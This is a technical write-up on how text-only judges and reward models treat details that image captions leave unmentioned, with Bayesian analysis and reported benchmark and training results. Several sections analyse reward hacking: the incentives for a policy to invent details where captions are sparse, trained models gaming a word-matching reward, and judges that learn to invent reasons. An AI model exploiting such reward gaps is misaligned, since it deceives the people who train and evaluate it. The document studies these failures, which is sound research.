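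### Checking unmentioned claims against the photograph

SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, gives a partial answer to how often an unmentioned claim is true. Its premises are captions of Flickr photographs (*Visual Entailment*, 2019). A claim that SNLI labels as neutral is therefore an unmentioned claim about a real photograph, and people can check it against the photograph.

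Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020), in *e-SNLI-VE*, had crowd workers do this for the neutral pairs in the dataset's validation and test sets:

| Label after seeing the photograph | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Still neutral | 62% |
| Contradiction | 21% |
| Entailment | 17% |

Of every 100 claims about details the text doesn't mention, a closed-world judge, which treats such claims as false, would reject 17 that the photograph shows to be true. A judge that accepted all 100 would accept 21 that the photograph shows to be false. An open-world judge, which treats such claims as unknown, would avoid both mistakes but leave those 38 claims undecided.

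The labels are somewhat noisy. When the researchers checked 150 of the originally neutral pairs, they disagreed with 12% of the new labels and 31% of the old ones. Three of the researchers also labelled 100 random examples, and all three agreed on only 54. Much of the disagreement concerned emotions read from a face, matters of taste such as whether a sign is ugly, and vague words like "crowded". A judge that sees the image will have trouble with such claims too.

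These percentages probably understate how often a policy's unmentioned claims are true. SNLI's writers saw only the caption and made up neutral sentences that might be true, whereas a policy receives the image and usually bases its claims on it. If 90% of its unmentioned claims are true, a closed-world judge that rejects them all will be wrong about 90% of them.

More captions can settle some of the open claims. In an example from *e-ViL* (2021), a caption about a man and woman getting married leaves open whether they are inside a church. Two other captions of the photograph mention sunlight and an open-air wedding, so the claim that they are in a church is false. The researchers used an inference model to compare each neutral claim with all five captions of its photograph, and discarded the label if the captions together pointed strongly to entailment or contradiction. In a hand-checked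 sample, this cut the error rate among neutral labels from 39% to 24%. On the relabelled validation set, the rate fell only to 30%, because even five captions left open many claims that the photograph itself could settle.

### When a missing mention is evidence

If a caption lists every animal in a photograph and doesn't mention a dog, there probably isn't one. There may well be one under the table, though, if the caption is a single line about a birthday party. By Bayes' rule, a caption that doesn't mention a dog is stronger evidence that there isn't one if it would probably have mentioned any dog in the photograph.

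Let $\pi$ be the probability that a detail is present, before the judge reads the description. Let $s$ be the chance that the description mentions the detail if it is present, and $f$ the chance that it mentions the detail if it is absent. If the description doesn't mention it, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{no mention}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

When $s = f$, this probability equals $\pi$, and the missing mention provides no evidence. The larger $s$ is relative to $f$, the lower the probability.

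For a text judge, $\pi$ should take the policy's answer into account. If the policy is right nine times out of ten when it reports an object, the judge should start from $\pi = 0.9$. The table gives results for $\pi = 0.9$ and $\pi = 0.5$.

| Description and detail | $s$ | $f$ | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful list of all animals, a dog | 98% | 1% | 2% | 15% |
| One-sentence human caption, a person | 93.1% | 12.5% | 7% | 42% |
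| Short human caption, an average object | 34% | 0% | 40% | 86% |
| One-line caption, a dog in the background | 10% | 0% | 47% | 89% |

The rates for dogs are invented. The rates for people come from *NOBODY Was There* (Madinei, Wen and Eckstein, 2026), which analysed about ten human captions for each of 1,613 images. Captioners were asked to guess in one sentence what might be happening. They sometimes described an unseen person's actions, so $f$ is above zero. The rate for an average object comes from *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015), which found that captions named an average of 2.7 of 8.04 main objects. For these objects, $f$ is assumed to be zero because people rarely invent objects.

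The same short caption can thus be nearly complete for people and very incomplete for everything else. A judge could reasonably doubt an answer that adds a person but not one that adds a chair. An object's size also matters. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, compared COCO's captions with its object labels and found that, for many of the objects captions most often left out, most of the unmentioned examples were small or medium-sized in the picture.

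Models can mention absent things in their captions more often than people do. Madinei and colleagues found that 22 open vision-language models mentioned a person in 48.8% of their captions of scenes without one, though they mentioned visible people about as often as humans did. If half of all photographs contain people, a photograph whose caption mentions a person has an 88% chance of containing one when a human wrote the caption, but only about a 66% chance when one of these models did. A text judge that takes every mention of a person in these models' captions as fact would therefore be wrong about a third of the time.

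Counts, positions and breeds need a different analysis, because the alternative to three cups is usually a different number of cups rather than none. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) explains that people try to be informative but brief, so their captions omit counts and spatial details unless something calls for them. A writer would probably put "cups" for three or for four, so the word doesn't favour either count, just as "puppies" gives no reason to doubt that the puppies are labradoodles.

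Sometimes a missing mention even supports the claim. Misra and colleagues show a photograph of a yellow Vespa whose caption gives its colour and one of yellow bananas whose caption doesn't, because people tend to leave out what is typical. Suppose 95% of photographed bananas are yellow and the rest are green, and captions mention the colour of 5% of yellow bananas and 60% of green ones. If a caption gives no colour, the probability that the bananas are yellow is

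$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.95}{0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.40} = 0.978$$

It has risen from 95% to about 98%. A closed-world judge would reject the claim that they are yellow.

Developers can make missing mentions more informative by having the perception model list everything of a certain kind, such as every animal or every price. But the list has to be nearly complete. If it includes 90% of the animals present and never invents one, and 90% of the animals the policy reports are present, an animal that the policy reports and the list omits still has a 47% chance of being there. This calculation assumes that the list and the policy make independent mistakes, so the real figure will be different if both tend to miss or misidentify partly hidden animals.

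### Three ways to verify claims about a film

A small study from August 2026, Kumar's *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, shows how much the treatment of neutral claims can matter. Its system answered questions about a video and then checked its own claims. A 2-billion-parameter vision-language model captioned a frame every five seconds. For each question, a 3-billion-parameter language model read the most relevant captions and drafted an answer as a list of timestamped claims. A verifier then checked each claim against the frame at its timestamp.

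The test used one film, the ten-minute animation *Big Buck Bunny*, and 12 questions. Five were factual, two asked about the beginning or end, and five had a false premise, for example by asking about the colour of a car when the film has no car. The language model's answers contained 40 claims. Kumar tried three verifiers.

The vision model saw the frame and the claim and had to decide whether the image supported the claim. It flagged none of the 40 claims and even confirmed that the car was blue. Its reasons usually just restated the claim.

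The vision model captioned the frame without seeing the claim, and the language model then judged whether the caption supported the claim. When the prompt asked for a strict answer, the language model flagged all 40 claims, including one that said "squirrel" where the caption said "squirrel character". It flagged none when the prompt allowed paraphrase.

A small model trained for natural language inference replaced the language model and read the blind captions. If it didn't label a claim as entailed, Kumar also tried the captions of neighbouring frames. Any claim still labelled neutral or contradicted counted as unverified.

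| Claims from | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| False-premise questions | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Questions about the beginning or end | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The classifier caught 11 of the 14 false-premise claims. In the other three, the language model had avoided the false premise and described something that was in the frame, so they weren't errors. Of the 11 it caught, 7 were neutral, so an open-world rule that flagged only contradictions would have caught 4. Kumar's explanation is that a caption of a frame without a car describes what is there and doesn't mention the lack of a car, so it seldom directly contradicts a claim about one.

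The test was very favourable to the closed-world rule, so this result is weaker support for the rule than it looks. The same vision model wrote both the captions that the language model based its claims on and the captions used to check them, so almost every true claim was about something that the vision model tends to mention. The test included hardly any true details that a caption would leave out, such as the puppies' breed, and those are the claims that a closed-world rule gets wrong.

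The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The classifier flagged 12 of 40 claims (30%) according to the counts above, but a table comparing the designs gives its rate as 68%. The same table gives 12% for the language model, which according to the text flagged either everything or nothing. A sample of one film and 40 claims is too small for the exact rates to mean much. The useful findings are that a few words in the prompt could reverse a small judge's behaviour, and that most of the fabricated claims were neutral rather than contradicted.

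### Stating the rule in the prompt

If the judge's default behaviour is unreliable, a developer might tell it whether to treat unmentioned details as false or unknown. Two recent benchmarks test how well language models follow such instructions. Both use text records rather than captions, so their results apply to text judges only by analogy.

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, November 2026) presents each of 320 short scenarios three times, once each under an open-world, a closed-world and a local rule. The prompt always states the rule and names the kinds of fact on which the record is complete. In one scenario, a service needs to pass its unit tests and have approval before it can go live. The record shows that it passed the tests but doesn't mention approval. The claim that the service may go live is unknown under the open-world rule and false under the closed-world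 rule. Under the local rule, it is false if the prompt lists permission to go live among the facts on which the record is complete.

The correct answer can change with the rule in 192 scenarios. The table's second column shows the share of these scenarios that a model got right in all three versions. The last two columns cover only the local rule. All figures are percentages.

| Model | All 960 questions | All three versions right | Missing fact is false | Missing fact is unknown |
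|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 31.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 52.4 |

The most common mistake was to answer "unknown" when the local rule made the missing fact false. Overall accuracy hides this mistake because many questions have the same answer under every rule. A fixed baseline can score 90% overall without ever getting all three versions right.

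Another test in ClosureBench gives the model one source that is complete for certain facts and another that is only partial, which is closer to the situation of a judge that receives an object list and a caption together. DeepSeek V4 Flash never treated an open fact as false in the table above, but it did so in 29.7% of the relevant cases in this test. The direction of a model's errors can evidently change with the format of the question.

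### Recognising that a source is incomplete

Captions don't usually come with a list of the kinds of fact they cover, so a judge has to infer it. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, August 2026) tested this ability with a benchmark called CROWN-QA. Its main part has 2,500 pairs of examples. The two examples in each pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in the description of the source.

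One question is whether a conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The evidence is a list of three titles, none containing that phrase. In one version, the list comes from the "master index" of the proceedings, so the answer is no. In the other, it comes from a "highlights digest", which may omit papers, so the answer is unknown.

The table gives two error rates for each model and prompt. The first is how often the model answered "no" when the correct answer was "unknown", which is the closed-world mistake. The second is how often it answered "unknown" when the evidence justified "no".

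| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule stated | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule and "if uncertain, answer unknown" | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |

Without a rule, all three models were more likely to treat a missing fact as false than to be too cautious. Stating the rule helped, and step-by-step reasoning usually did too. Compared with stating the rule alone, telling the models to answer "unknown" when uncertain mostly replaced one error with the other.

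The source's wording mattered more than the prompt. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models judged both members correctly in 95–100% of pairs when the text plainly stated whether the source was complete. When the wording only implied this, as in "master index" and "highlights digest", they did so in 6–15% of pairs. They usually recognised the complete source but treated the partial one as complete too.

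A caption covers only some of an image's details, usually without indicating that it is partial. If the result carries over to captions, many text judges will treat them as complete unless prompted otherwise. A simple precaution is to state in the prompt that the description is partial and to name any kinds of fact for which it is complete. Nobody seems to have tested this with captions.

Stating the rule isn't enough. Min and colleagues also used title lists from real conference proceedings. With the rule in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B answered "unknown" every time, even when the list was complete. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 99% of the complete lists but correctly answered "unknown" for only 3% of the partial ones.

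Models thus treated unmentioned details as unknown too often on ClosureBench and as false too often on CROWN-QA. The main reason for the difference is probably that ClosureBench states which facts are complete, while CROWN-QA leaves the model to infer this. When Min and colleagues asked models to write down what the evidence covered before deciding, 45–72% of the incorrect outputs first went wrong in that description. But the benchmarks also tested different models, and neither included the strongest ones available in late 2026.

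### An empty caption and an option to decline

Yang and colleagues ran a simpler test while choosing a reader for CaptionQA. They gave candidate models questions about images but no captions. Qwen2.5-72B, the reader they chose, picked "Cannot answer from the caption" 92.61% of the time, and GPT-5 did slightly better. The remaining 7% may include yes/no questions, which don't have that option in CaptionQA.

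A capable language model can recognise that evidence is missing when it is given none at all and the answer options include a way to decline. This is harder with a real caption, because the model has to notice that a fluent description of the scene leaves out a particular fact. Many judges also cannot decline, because they must return a score or choose between two answers.

### A paired test for trained reward models

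No published study appears to have measured how reward models that output a single score treat details a caption doesn't mention. The experiments above used models that write an answer or choose a label. Single-score reward models learn their behaviour from preference pairs, and their developers may never have decided whether an unmentioned detail should count as false or unknown.

The nearest work, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), tests whether reward models, some with a numerical output, score a well-supported answer to a legal question above a flawed one. The flaws include hallucinations, unsupported conclusions and needless refusals. A model can pass by penalizing unsupported claims even slightly, so the result doesn't show whether it treats them as false or as unproven.

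A direct test could use the puppies. One answer is "There are four puppies" and the other is "There are four labradoodle puppies". The reward model scores both answers with each of three descriptions, which differ only in the breed:

| Description | Relation to "labradoodle" |
|---|---|
| Four labradoodle puppies on a light blue rug | supports |
| Four puppies on a light blue rug | doesn't mention |
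| Four poodle puppies on a light blue rug | contradicts |

For each description, let $\Delta$ be the score of the answer with the breed minus the score of the answer without it. The treatment of the missing detail is then

$$\kappa = \frac{\Delta_{\text{supports}} - \Delta_{\text{no mention}}}{\Delta_{\text{supports}} - \Delta_{\text{contradicts}}}$$

The model treats an unmentioned breed like a confirmed one when $\kappa = 0$ and like a contradicted one when $\kappa = 1$. As an invented example, suppose mentioning the breed changes the score by +0.5 when the description supports it, −1.0 when the description omits it and −1.5 when the description contradicts it. Then $\kappa = 1.5/2.0 = 0.75$, which is fairly close to a closed-world reading.

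Bayes' rule gives a target for $\kappa$. If a claim has probability $p$ of being true when the description doesn't mention it, a sensible score change is the average of the other two, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$, so $\kappa$ should equal $1 - p$. For a policy that is right about breeds 90% of the time, $\kappa$ should be about 0.1. A model with $\kappa = 0.75$ scores the claim as if it had a 25% chance of being true.

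Reward models often score longer answers higher, but this bias mostly cancels out because the same two answers appear with every description. The descriptions should also be about equally long, for instance by putting a harmless detail in place of the breed. If the two terms in the denominator are nearly equal, the model is not using the description's information about the breed, and $\kappa$ is meaningless.

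Two variations of the test would separate the possible readings. The first repeats it with common and rare breeds. If the model judges by plausibility, $\kappa$ would be low for common breeds and high for rare ones. The second uses an answer that adds a cat, and descriptions that begin by stating that they name every animal in the photograph. If the model has a local closed-world reading, it should give a higher $\kappa$ for the cat but not for the breed.

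The same test works for a prompted judge that compares two answers, using the share of wins instead of the score. The judge should compare each pair in both orders. When Madinei and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to choose between its own caption and a version without people, it chose the version without people 85% of the time when that version came second, but only 57% when it came first.

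## Which wrong answers escape a penalty and which right ones are punished

The scoring of many of an answer's claims depends on how the judge treats details the description omits, but the description can also contain errors. To compare all the cases, suppose the perception model adds an OCR transcript to the café caption, and the transcript misreads the price of a flat white as £3.30. The description now omits the number of cups and the side of the till, and gives the wrong price.

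Three hypothetical judges read this description. All of them reward claims it supports and penalize claims it contradicts. They differ on plausible claims it doesn't mention, which the accepting judge rewards, the neutral judge ignores, and the closed-world judge penalizes. In the table, a false penalty is a penalty for a correct claim, and a missed error is a wrong claim that isn't penalized.

| Claim | Truth | Description | Accepting judge | Neutral judge | Closed-world judge |
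|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A till stands on the counter | true | supports | pays | pays | pays |
| There are three cups | true | doesn't mention | pays | does nothing | charges (false penalty) |
| A flat white costs £3.80 | true | contradicts | charges (false penalty) | charges (false penalty) | charges (false penalty) |
| A flat white costs £3.30 | false | supports | pays (missed error) | pays (missed error) | pays (missed error) |
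| There are four cups | false | doesn't mention | pays (missed error) | does nothing (missed error) | charges |
| The price board is under the counter | false | contradicts | charges | charges | charges |

With the misread price, all three judges penalize the correct answer and reward the wrong one. A judge with the image could correct this by checking the price against it, which a text judge can't do. In *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a captioning model with a judge that compares its captions with a reference caption and checks each disagreement against the image. If the reference is wrong, the caption isn't penalized for disagreeing with it.

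Suppose each judge pays 1 point and charges 3. Answer A (three cups, left of the till, £3.80) and answer B (four cups, right of the till, £3.30) then score as follows:

| Judge | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | −1 | 3 |
| Neutral | −3 | 1 |
| Closed-world | −9 | −5 |

B wins by 4 points every time, although it is wrong on all three details. The two answers make the same number of unmentioned claims, so the rule for those claims changes both scores equally and the misread price decides the result. The rule matters when one answer makes more of these claims than the other, and a policy can change how many it makes during training.

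### What an invented detail earns

Suppose the policy adds a detail that it has made up. The judge pays $b$ for a claim it accepts and charges $c$ for one it rejects. Let $k$ be the description's coverage, the share of relevant visible facts that it states. With probability $k$ the description states the fact that exposes the invention, and otherwise it doesn't mention the matter. From an accepting judge, the invention earns on average

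$$(1-k)\,b - k\,c$$

This is positive when $k < b/(b+c)$. With $b = 1$ and $c = 3$, inventing details pays if the description covers less than a quarter of the relevant facts. The next table gives the average reward for one added detail at $k = 0.2$:

| Judge | True detail | Invented detail |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | $b = +1.0$ | $(1-k)b - kc = +0.2$ |
| Neutral | $kb = +0.2$ | $-kc = -0.6$ |
| Closed-world | $kb - (1-k)c = -2.2$ | $-c = -3.0$ |

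Even the accepting judge gives a higher reward for a true detail than for an invented one, so a policy that can see how many cups there are scores best by reporting the right number. The reward for inventing details matters when the policy can't make something out or has no true details left to report.

In practice, a policy is more likely to guess a detail than to invent one from nothing. Suppose the detail is true with probability $p$. If the description covered everything, stating the detail would raise the average reward when $pb > (1-p)c$, which here means $p > 0.75$. The threshold is the same under the neutral judge, because the average reward is $k\,[\,pb - (1-p)c\,]$, which is positive for the same values of $p$. Under the accepting judge, the average reward is $b - (1-p)k(b+c)$. At $k = 0.2$, this is +0.6 for a guess with $p = 0.5$, and the policy gains by stating every guess.

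The neutral judge's weakness is that it fails to penalize four in five invented details and fails to reward four in five true ones. Training still pushes in the right direction, but it needs more examples as a result.

The closed-world judge makes the policy say too little. Even a detail that is certainly true loses 2.2 points on average, and it would break even only if it had a 75% chance of appearing in the description. The policy does best by saying what a captioner would say. With the original café caption, the closed-world judge scores the fully correct answer A at −9, while "There are cups and a till on a counter" earns points without answering any of the questions. A real judge would probably also penalize that reply for being unresponsive, but for an open request such as "Describe this photograph", nothing would discourage short answers that imitate captions.

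Hedged answers can also escape a penalty, because a phrase like "three or four cups" is hard for any description to contradict. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains captioning models with a judge that sees the image, counts such phrases as errors when the image supports a definite claim, and deducts more if a caption overuses "possibly" or "might be". A text-only judge could also penalise those words, but it can't check whether the cups were easy to count.

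### When the calculation holds

The calculation assumes that the description is accurate, that the judge reads it correctly and that each claim adds to or subtracts from the total separately. Many judges instead give a single overall mark, which an extra detail may not raise. If $b$ is zero, inventing a detail scores $-kc$ even with an accepting judge, so the danger depends on whether the judge rewards detail. If the score is the share of claims that the judge accepts, an undetected invention can still raise the score of an answer that contains a rejected claim. For example, adding one to an answer with one accepted and one rejected claim raises the score from 1/2 to 2/3.

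A coverage of 0.2 is also low for a modern caption. In a test by Yang and colleagues, a reader answered 87% of questions about natural photographs correctly from GPT-5's detailed captions. If $k$ were 0.87, an invention would lose about 2.5 points on average and a closed-world judge would reward true details. With one-sentence captions, accuracy was 41.6%, including some lucky guesses. That is above the threshold of 0.25 but below the threshold of 0.5 for a judge that deducts no more for an error than it awards for a correct claim.

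Those questions were mostly about things in the picture, though. A caption that covers the visible objects well may still fail to rule out an invented one. In Kumar's film test, for example, the captions contradicted only 4 of 11 fabricated claims. So $k$ for an invented plant could be much lower than the caption's overall coverage.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the description covers a random selection of facts. Lu and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their analysis of VCap. They treat an image as $N$ facts, of which the reference caption contains a random $m$, and assume that the judge catches an error only if it concerns one of those $m$ facts. The chance that $e$ errors all escape is then

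$$\prod_{j=0}^{e-1} \frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

When the reference includes 10 of 50 facts, a single error escapes a penalty 80% of the time, and five errors all escape 31% of the time. A short reference weakens the pressure against errors, but each additional error still makes it less likely that they all escape. Lu and colleagues therefore conclude that training should push the number of errors towards zero however short the reference is.

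This conclusion depends on errors earning nothing when they escape a penalty, as with the neutral judge. It also depends on the reference being a random sample, but captions consistently leave out the same kinds of fact, such as materials and distances. Suppose half of all details have a coverage of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. With the point values used above, an invention loses 1 point on average across both halves, but it earns an average of 0.6 if the policy makes things up only where coverage is 0.1. The policy can learn to do this without knowing anything about the captioner, because reinforcement learning will strengthen whichever inventions score well.

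### Disputed scores on MMHal-Bench

Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, found both kinds of mistake in MMHal-Bench, which uses a text-only GPT-4 judge. After seeing unexpected results, they compared two models' wins and losses by hand and disagreed with the judge's score in 21 of 96 cases (about 20%). The judge had passed some answers that contained hallucinations and marked some valid answers as hallucinated. In many cases they thought it had underrated how helpful an answer was.

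This looks much worse than the 94% agreement with people that Sun and colleagues reported, but that figure covered only whether an answer contained a hallucination, whereas Amirloo and colleagues disputed the score. Amirloo and colleagues also checked newer models, which may have given more of the extra detail that a judge with a short reference can misjudge. They don't report how many of the 21 mistakes went in each direction, so we can't tell whether missed errors or false penalties were more common. They blame the text-only evidence, which fits their examples, but some of the mistakes could be misreadings by GPT-4.

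They then gave the same prompt, with the image, to GPT-4o. This changed which training methods seemed to work. The table shows scores from 0 to 6 for one model, LLaVA 1.6-7B, before and after preference training with data from a set called POVID:

| Training | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4o with the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| Fixed pairs of answers | 3.16 | 3.07 |
| Pairs sampled during training | 2.88 | 2.94 |
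| A mixture of both | 2.83 | 3.10 |

By the text judge's scores, the mixed method made the model worse, but the judge with the image ranked it best of the three. The benchmark has only 96 questions and the judging model also changed, so the exact differences aren't very reliable. Still, a developer who relied on the text judge would have discarded the mixed method.

### Five text judges that can outvote GPT-4o

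Dai and colleagues used text judges to choose training data for CAREVL, a judge that sees the image. GPT-4o looked at each image and picked the better of two answers. Five text reward models then voted on the same pair after reading a caption by Qwen2-VL-72B. If at least four agreed with GPT-4o, the pair went into the high-confidence set for the first stage of training. The remaining pairs were used in a second stage of preference training.

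In the second stage, if at least four of the five text judges disagreed with GPT-4o, which had seen the image, Dai and colleagues replaced its label with theirs. A caption that misread the café's price as £3.30 could therefore lead all five judges to vote for answer B and reverse a correct label.

If the caption instead omits the deciding detail and each text judge guesses independently, there is a 19% chance (6/32) that at least four of them side with GPT-4o, and the same chance that at least four side against it. About four-fifths of such pairs would then miss the high-confidence set, and nearly one-fifth would get a label that contradicts GPT-4o's purely by chance. Real reward models would agree more often because they share preferences, but not because of anything in the image. The high-confidence set would therefore contain too few pairs that depend on details captions leave out.

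Dai and colleagues tested the method by removing one component after another. Each row of this table also lacks the components removed in the rows above it:

| Version of CAREVL (Qwen2-VL-7B) | Overall accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Simpler choice of rejected examples | 54.9% | 56.0% |
| No preference training | 54.3% | 55.0% |
| No text judges | 49.8% | 55.3% |

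The benchmark, VL-RewardBench, also has categories for general questions and hallucinations. *MR. Judge* (Pi, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that CAREVL's scores in these two categories came from an outdated script that mixed parts of them. The overall and reasoning scores are unaffected.

Removing all the components lowered accuracy by 18 points overall but by only 1 point on reasoning. Most of the overall drop came from the choice of rejected examples, and 4.5 points came from the text judges. The judges evidently helped overall even though they saw only a caption, but reasoning accuracy rose by 0.3 points without them.

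Dai and colleagues suggest that short captions are to blame. A text judge can't follow reasoning about details the caption omits, so few reasoning pairs would reach the high-confidence set. They didn't test this by counting those pairs or trying longer captions, and their results offer little support for this explanation. Removing the text judges should have restored the missing pairs, yet accuracy hardly changed. But the unfiltered pairs would have had noisier labels, which might have cancelled the benefit, or a model of this size may be hard to improve on reasoning.

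To create training material for a judge with vision, Pi and colleagues had a text-only reasoning model explain why one answer was better than others. The model worked from image descriptions, which sometimes lacked the details needed to decide, so the researchers gave it a hint about the correct answer. Another model then removed any mention of the hint and replaced "image description" with "image". This keeps the labels right, but some explanations may appeal to visual evidence that the text-only model never had. A judge trained on them could learn to invent reasons for its verdicts.

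### What happened in training

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward with a rule close to the closed-world reading. The researchers trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their basic reward did not use the image. It scored each response on whether the model was right to answer or refuse and on the words it shared with a reference answer.

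A second version added a list of about 19 phrases per image, naming visible objects, people, attributes and actions. It rewarded answers for mentioning items on the list and subtracted 1.6 times the share of the answer's content words that were in neither the list nor the reference. If 4 of 10 content words were in neither, the penalty was 0.64, more than the 0.5 reward for correctly deciding to answer a harmless question. The program only matched words, so it would count "register" as invented if the list and reference used "till" instead.

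A large vision-language model then checked the trained models' answers for reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns reward without doing the task properly:

| Model size (parameters) | Hacking without the list | Hacking with the list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The test set had 320 questions, so each increase amounts to only 7 to 11 answers, but there was an increase at all four sizes. Yao and colleagues attribute the increases to models earning the bonus by naming listed objects without using the image properly. The penalty for unlisted words may also have contributed, since the researchers added it at the same time as the bonus.

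The result provides little evidence about omissions in particular, because "hacking" here mostly means needless refusals and stock replies. Every version of the reward also penalized length, so shorter answers wouldn't be evidence of a closed-world effect. Using a vision-language model as the checker reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%, but the questions were about charts, so the difference could come from the task.

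Training with a judge that sees the image can also make a model say less. When *ClaimDiff-RL* trained a captioning model on a single overall score from such a judge, hallucinations fell, but the captions became much shorter and omitted more facts. The model's score for describing object counts fell from 44.1 to 37.0, and to 31.1 when the judge had no reference caption. Shorter answers after training with a text judge therefore wouldn't prove that details missing from the image descriptions were the cause.

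The same project's main method penalizes each error separately, and severe errors more heavily. When the penalty for the most severe errors rose from 1 to 2, and the penalty for moderate ones from 1 to 1.5, hallucinations fell from 2.18 to 1.32 per caption while missing facts rose from 0.49 to 0.92. Raising $c$ to discourage hallucinations will probably also make the model leave out more true details.

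Captions get longer when the penalty for wrong answers is low. CapRL has a language model without vision answer questions from a caption, and rewards the captioner for correct answers. A wrong answer earns no less than a missing one, so $c$ is effectively zero. If the questions have four options, a reader with no information would be right a quarter of the time, and the captioner gains by stating any detail it would get right more often than that. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) found that CapRL's 3-billion-parameter model wrote captions about three times as long as its base model's (an average length of 403 against 131). A reader answered more questions correctly from the longer captions, and the score for correctness and coverage rose from 43.3 to 48.6, but the captions did worse in head-to-head comparisons of quality.

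Ye and colleagues warn that rewards of this kind can encourage hallucinated detail, and *CCCaption* (2026) also attributes wordy captions and severe hallucinations to reinforcement learning. The length figures support the claim about wordiness. The combined score for correctness and coverage rose, which gives no sign of more hallucinations but doesn't rule them out.

Rewards based on text can help. Zhang and colleagues improved a video model's question answering with scores from a judge that read captions, though accuracy on questions wouldn't show whether the model had also begun adding false details that nobody asked about. Compagnoni and colleagues, who trained a model using object lists, measured both invented objects and coverage. Both fell, but they didn't vary how complete the list was.

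No published training run appears to isolate the effect of omissions. The closest may be a test by Lu and colleagues, who removed the image from VCap's reward and, separately, each half of the reward. They report the failures that their analysis predicts. According to that analysis, a reward without the image will absorb the reference caption's mistakes and favour superficial matches in wording, so the prediction concerns misstatements more than missing facts.

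A cleaner experiment would start with descriptions detailed enough to check almost every claim against, then delete facts at random to produce versions with, say, 90%, 50% and 20% coverage. The same policy would train on each version twice, once with a judge told to accept plausible unmentioned claims and once with a judge told to reject them. People looking at the images would then count the true and invented details in the resulting answers. If the incentive calculation is right, then as coverage falls, answers trained under the accepting judge should contain more invented details, and answers trained under the rejecting judge should contain fewer true ones.

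## Descriptions written for the question

Many of the omissions in earlier sections happen because the captioner has to guess which facts the judge will need. A developer can reduce the guesswork by showing it the question:

1. The perception model receives the image and the question.
2. It describes whatever bears on the question and may leave out the rest.
3. The text judge scores the answers using this description.

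The captioner now receives the question as well as the image, so the description changes from $d = P(v)$ to $d = P(v, q)$. The judge still has no access to the image, but the captioner can focus on the facts relevant to the question.

### Four levels of conditioning

A developer can give the captioner no guidance, a list of topics, the question, or the question together with the candidate answers. For the café photograph, the captions might be as follows (all four are invented):

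| The captioner receives | Caption | Details that return |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | Cups and a till stand on a café counter beneath a price board. | none |
| Image and topics (objects, counts, positions, text) | Objects: cups, till, counter, price board. Counts: three cups. Positions: the board is above the counter. Text: "Flat white £3.80". | number, price |
| Image and question | Three cups stand to the left of the till. The board prices a flat white at £3.80. | number, side, price |
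| Image, question, answers A and B | There are three cups, not four, to the left of the till. A flat white costs £3.80; the digit after the point is an 8, not a 3. | number, side, price, and a second look at the disputed digit |

The topic list includes positions but doesn't specify which ones, so the captioner reports where the board is and leaves out the side of the till. The question removes that ambiguity. The answers also show the captioner where a misreading would do the most harm.

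The change in the prompt can be small. *QG-CoC* (2025), which works with questions about several images, has one prompt for a detailed description of each image and another for "a question-relevant image caption" of each.

Captions written for a specific question or answer require more calls to the perception model than generic captions do. Suppose a developer has 50 questions about one photograph and the policy answers each of them eight times. One generic caption, or one caption guided by a topic list, serves all 400 answers. Writing a caption for each question takes 50 calls. Writing one for each answer takes 400, as many as an image judge would need to score the answers one at a time. The captioner could instead read all eight answers to a question together, but the policy keeps producing new answers during training, so the developer would keep needing new captions, whereas a caption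 written for the question alone could be reused.

### A list of topics can make captions worse

In CaptionQA, Yang and colleagues tested a prompt that listed the categories they had used to generate the benchmark's questions. They asked the model for a description "from the following perspectives" and told it to skip any that didn't apply. The captioner therefore had an outline of what the test would cover. Compared with the prompt for a very long caption, scores still fell in 23 of the 25 broad categories, by 10.8 points on average. As with GPT-5's document captions, the models tended to write short entries that named each aspect but hardly described it.

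The size of the drop depended on the model:

| Captioning model | Very long caption | Topic list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.1 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5 | 89.8 | 83.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 68.8 | 62.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 80.1 | 65.3 |

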